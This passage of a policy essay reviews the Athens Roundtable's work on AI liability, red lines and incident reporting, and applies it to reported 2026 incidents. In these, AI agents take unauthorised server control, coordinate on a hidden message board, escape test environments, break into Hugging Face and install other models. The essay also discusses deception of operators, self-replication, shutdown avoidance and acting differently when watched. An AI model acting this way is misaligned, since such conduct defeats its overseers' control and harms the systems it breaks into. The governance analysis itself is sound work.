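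Liability was on the Roundtable's agenda by its third edition, which the Council of Europe (2021) co-hosted online. ILSA's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law 2021 Edition* (2021), an announcement for law students, advertised a session on civil liability. A year later, the programme for a panel at the European Parliament included the question of how to allocate responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

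In 2023 the forum moved to Washington and turned to foundation models, large models that companies can adapt to many purposes. Liability regimes were again a planned topic, according to the organisers' preview, *Bridging the gap in AI governance and the rule of law* (2023). The 2024 edition in Paris was about accountability and aimed to change companies' incentives at every stage of an AI system's life, according to *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance* (2024). These previews and programmes show what the organisers wanted to discuss but don't report any conclusions.

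The seventh edition took place in London on 4 December 2025, with about 140 participants, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). There was no public sign of an eighth by late November 2026. The forum has met between 30 November and 9 December in each of the past five years, so an eighth could still take place.

### The London sessions

The London meeting included two closed sessions. In one, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed "red lines", meaning AI uses, capabilities and behaviour that governments should never permit. In the other, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents. Both groups included people from AI companies and government safety institutes. The rules forbade anyone to attribute a remark to a named person.

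The Future Society transcribed the discussions and wrote a report on each. It says the recommendations had notable support but not consensus. It had helped launch a global campaign for red lines three months earlier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The reports are good evidence of what well-informed people worried about at the end of 2025, but weak evidence that they agreed on a solution.

**Loss of control.** According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants considered it unacceptable for AI systems to deceive their operators, replicate themselves autonomously or avoid being shut down. They also worried that systems might improve themselves faster than people could supervise them. They discussed three prohibitions:

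- Models should not update their own weights in real time.
- Advanced models should have no direct access to the hardware they run on, or to large financial or cloud computing services.
- Models should not use hidden channels to coordinate with each other or with unauthorised people.

The access rule would make self-replication harder, because a copy needs a machine and may need money to rent one. But a company can only obey such a rule by refusing to grant access, and OpenAI's agents took administrator control of its internal server without being granted it. Participants foresaw this problem and warned that a capable model might exploit back doors or persuade people to act on its behalf.

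The ban on hidden channels might not have covered the message board that OpenAI's agents used, either. The board was unauthorised, but OpenAI's staff saw agents using one in May, and the METR team could read the messages afterwards.

Participants also wanted cloud providers to log large AI workloads, developers to monitor models' written reasoning, and regulators to check that companies follow their own safety policies. Logging might reveal a copy that rents a powerful server, but not a copy running on an architect's workstation. Regulators could start these checks quickly because the policies already exist, but a company can rewrite a policy that becomes inconvenient.

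The Roundtable came closest to the subject of criminal AI agents in its discussion of cyberattacks. The Future Society records a concern that AI systems could attack people or organisations, obtain money autonomously and "execute cyber-crimes", but it does not say who would be guilty.

The two red lines in this area don't deal with that danger directly. One would ban deploying models that can communicate in hidden codes. The other would keep models away from sensitive data and infrastructure until they had passed a security audit. The second might stop a government department from connecting an unsafe model to its own records. It wouldn't have protected the Medicare portal, because the Australian government hadn't given OpenAI's agent access to the non-public files.

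An annex also lists the autonomous discovery of unknown software flaws as an unacceptable risk. Banning this would have prevented tests like OpenAI's, but would also have stopped defenders from using AI to find and repair the same flaws.

**Incident reporting.** Most AI incidents come to light through journalists, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. Participants recommended compulsory reports of severe incidents, voluntary reports of near misses, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. But The Future Society says that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". Regulators can impose penalties but often lack the expertise to interpret a report. Government AI safety institutes often understand the technology, but they can't punish companies and depend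 on their goodwill to test models before release.

The Roundtable's most useful observation is that dangerous behaviour often appears first in models that a company uses internally, and companies generally have no duty to document it for outsiders. Participants wanted developers to record internal uses and tests before release, and to show these records to regulators in confidence. The Hugging Face break-in seven months later involved an unreleased research model, the kind of model this advice covered.

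Any reporting duty also depends on what counts as an incident. The public AI Incident Database accepts alleged near misses, so it could include almost every escape from a test. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident must cause harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify.

The Future Society summarises California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as covering "autonomous criminal conduct without human oversight", which sounds like a description of the July attack. But that part of the Act covers only catastrophes, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition still shows one way to write a law about AI crimes. For example, it covers conduct that would be theft if a human had done it, but it lists cyberattacks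 without that condition, so a court could identify an AI cyberattack without asking what the software intended.

**Liability.** Participants thought responsibility was too widely spread. A developer knows how its model works, while the business using it sees what happens in practice. Confidentiality clauses often prevent them from sharing this information, so each can blame the other. Participants recommended minimum duties for each role and suggested that governments consider strict liability for serious incidents where fault is too hard to prove. But they did not settle how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users, and the strict liability proposal concerns compensation, not criminal guilt.

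**Cooperation between countries.** The Future Society describes an incident in one country that involves a model from a second country running on infrastructure in a third, which is almost exactly the invented Australian case. Some participants wanted common definitions and coordinated enforcement, while others doubted that countries with different attitudes to risk could agree on them. The resulting recommendation is for national reporting systems that can exchange information without being identical. These would help Australia learn where an agent came from, but the recommendation doesn't cover which country should prosecute.

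Participants hoped that summits in 2026 would continue the work. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, G7 countries discussed sharing information about incidents, and the UN held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet the day after the Geneva meeting ended.

The Athens Roundtable has no rule on runaway AI agents that a lawyer could cite. Neither London report discusses who would be criminally responsible for an agent that copies itself onto strangers' computers and commits crimes there, and the question doesn't appear in the available programmes for earlier editions.

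### From narrow AI to AGI

The 2019 participants were mainly thinking about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. An example is a program that a law firm uses to sort documents by whether they are relevant to a lawsuit. Four questions are fairly easy to answer about such a program but harder to answer about AGI.

| Question | Document-sorting program | AGI | Assumption that may fail |
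|---|---|---|---|
| Can a court examine how it reached its output? | An expert runs the same documents through it again | An expert reconstructs weeks of choices, perhaps by several copies | Somebody can switch the system off and preserve it |
| Who certifies that it is competent? | A tester compares its results with those of experienced lawyers | A tester has to judge it without a complete list of its tasks | Its behaviour is foreseeable |
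| Who must report a failure? | The law firm or the supplier | Whoever notices, possibly a stranger | It has an identifiable operator |
| Who is accountable along the supply chain? | The developer, the supplier or the firm | The same parties, but the system may have changed itself or chosen new suppliers | A solvent defendant stands behind it |

One of the London red lines would let people challenge any AI-influenced decision that materially affects their lives. This principle works for AGI too, because a judge can reconsider a prisoner's sentence without understanding the system that suggested it, however intelligent that system is. But the victim of a break-in, such as the Australian health supplier, has no decision to appeal. The supplier needs to know what the agent did and what the company knew.

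Monitoring an agent's written reasoning may help answer those questions. But participants recognised that a system might behave well under observation while pursuing a different goal, in which case its written reasoning could mislead the court.

Nobody can inspect a human witness's mind either, so courts rely on conduct, documents and cross-examination. An expert could investigate an AGI in a similar way by testing a preserved copy in new situations and comparing its behaviour with the logs. That wouldn't work if the system were still running and changing itself, because the version the expert examined might differ from the one that broke in.

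**Certification.** The red-lines session considered a market of licensed private certifiers. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, certifiers would test models against it, and a developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. The Future Society points to UL Solutions, which certifies product safety, as evidence that such a system can work on a large scale.

A kettle behaves much the same in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but an AGI might recognise that it was in a laboratory and behave differently. Testers also could not list everything that customers would ask it to do. A certificate would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave on an unfamiliar task.

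Timing is another difficulty. Independent testing before a model's release had strong support in London, but the 2026 break-ins began during tests. Anthropic's incidents happened in an environment that an outside tester had supplied. Requiring more tests would give agents more chances to escape, unless somebody also inspected the test environment.

That inspection would probably be more useful than a general certificate of good behaviour. The inspector could check whether the environment had an internet connection, whether staff responded to alerts, and whether the command to stop the agent worked. These checks would also be useful for an AGI, although it might escape in a way no inspector had thought of.

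**Reporting.** When OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, they were probably seeing a near miss, as the London report uses the term. Its recommendations would have let OpenAI choose whether to report it. Voluntary reporting is reasonable for the document-sorting program, where a near miss might be a misfiled letter that a lawyer notices. But an operator may get only one chance to stop an agent that can copy itself, so a near miss with such an agent is a more important warning than its immediate harm suggests.

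Legislators could require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment or enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage. They would need to define these events narrowly, because a regulator who received a report of every security incident might miss the important ones.

A loose copy may have no operator to report it, so the duty would have to fall on any cloud provider or other host that learned of it.

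Participants also recommended automatic "circuit breakers", which would halt an AI system when it crossed a set limit. The idea comes from financial markets, where trading stops after a sudden fall in prices. A circuit breaker might have stopped OpenAI's test at the June alert, whatever the staff advised, if its designers had made that kind of alert a trigger. But an exchange can stop trading because the trades pass through its systems, and a developer can't halt a copy on somebody else's server that way.

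Article 25 of the EU's AI Act prevents companies from avoiding responsibility by passing a system along the supply chain. According to The Future Society, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's legal duties. If the law firm bought the document-sorting program and turned it into a tool for assessing asylum claims, the firm could become the provider.

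This rule assumes that a person or company made the change. But an AGI might rewrite its own tools, hire freelancers or install another developer's model, as Claude did when it installed Qwen in Palisade's experiments. Legislators could treat every such change as the act of whoever last controlled the system. That would identify a defendant, but the defendant might not be able to pay for the damage.

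### Should the law wait for harm?

Some people will argue that existing principles, firmly applied, are enough for general systems. Negligence law isn't limited to one technology, and it already governs human beings, who have general intelligence. The known mistakes of 2026, such as an unchecked internet connection and a test restarted after a serious warning, were also fairly ordinary, so a court can judge them without a theory of AGI.

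According to The Future Society, participants in London who favoured a reactive approach said precautionary rules could be burdensome, speculative and politically difficult to sustain. They wanted to gradually build the ability to respond, using evidence from real incidents. The forum's history gives this view some support. In 2019 its participants were concerned with software for legal work, and detailed rules based on those concerns would not have covered agents escaping from tests.

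Supporters of prevention replied that some harms can't be undone and can quickly become emergencies. The break-in at Hugging Face was over within days, while a lawsuit can take years. Hugging Face can survive that delay, and money could repair much of its loss. If an AGI had copied itself widely and disabled hospitals, a judgment several years later would do little for the patients. The possibility of paying damages would encourage companies to take only some care beforehand, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

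This is a strong argument for preventing the worst outcomes, but regulators would face some of the same obstacles as courts. Regulators would need to know who was developing a dangerous system and have the power to inspect it. They might reach a large laboratory in California but miss a small group using an open-weight model in another country. Participants also suggested stricter rules, or even a halt to development, once a system reached certain capabilities, but they had not yet defined those thresholds.

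Governments can use more than one approach. The London report recommends that developers identify and document the incidents their systems could plausibly cause, both before and after release. If a developer had to list "the agent leaves a test and enters another company's server", it would have a reason to check the test's connection beforehand, and it would struggle to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. If every developer had to make such a list, a company would gain less by avoiding awkward questions. Lawyers would probably try to keep the lists vague, so a regulator would have to reject any that were too general to be useful.

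Preventive rules should also cover systems that don't count as AGI. The Morris worm was a narrow program, but its author couldn't stop it once it had spread. A much more intelligent system might be easier to deal with if it ran only on its developer's servers, kept reliable logs and stopped on command. Legislators could apply the strictest rules to any system that might spread and become impossible for its operator to stop, without having to decide whether it was AGI.
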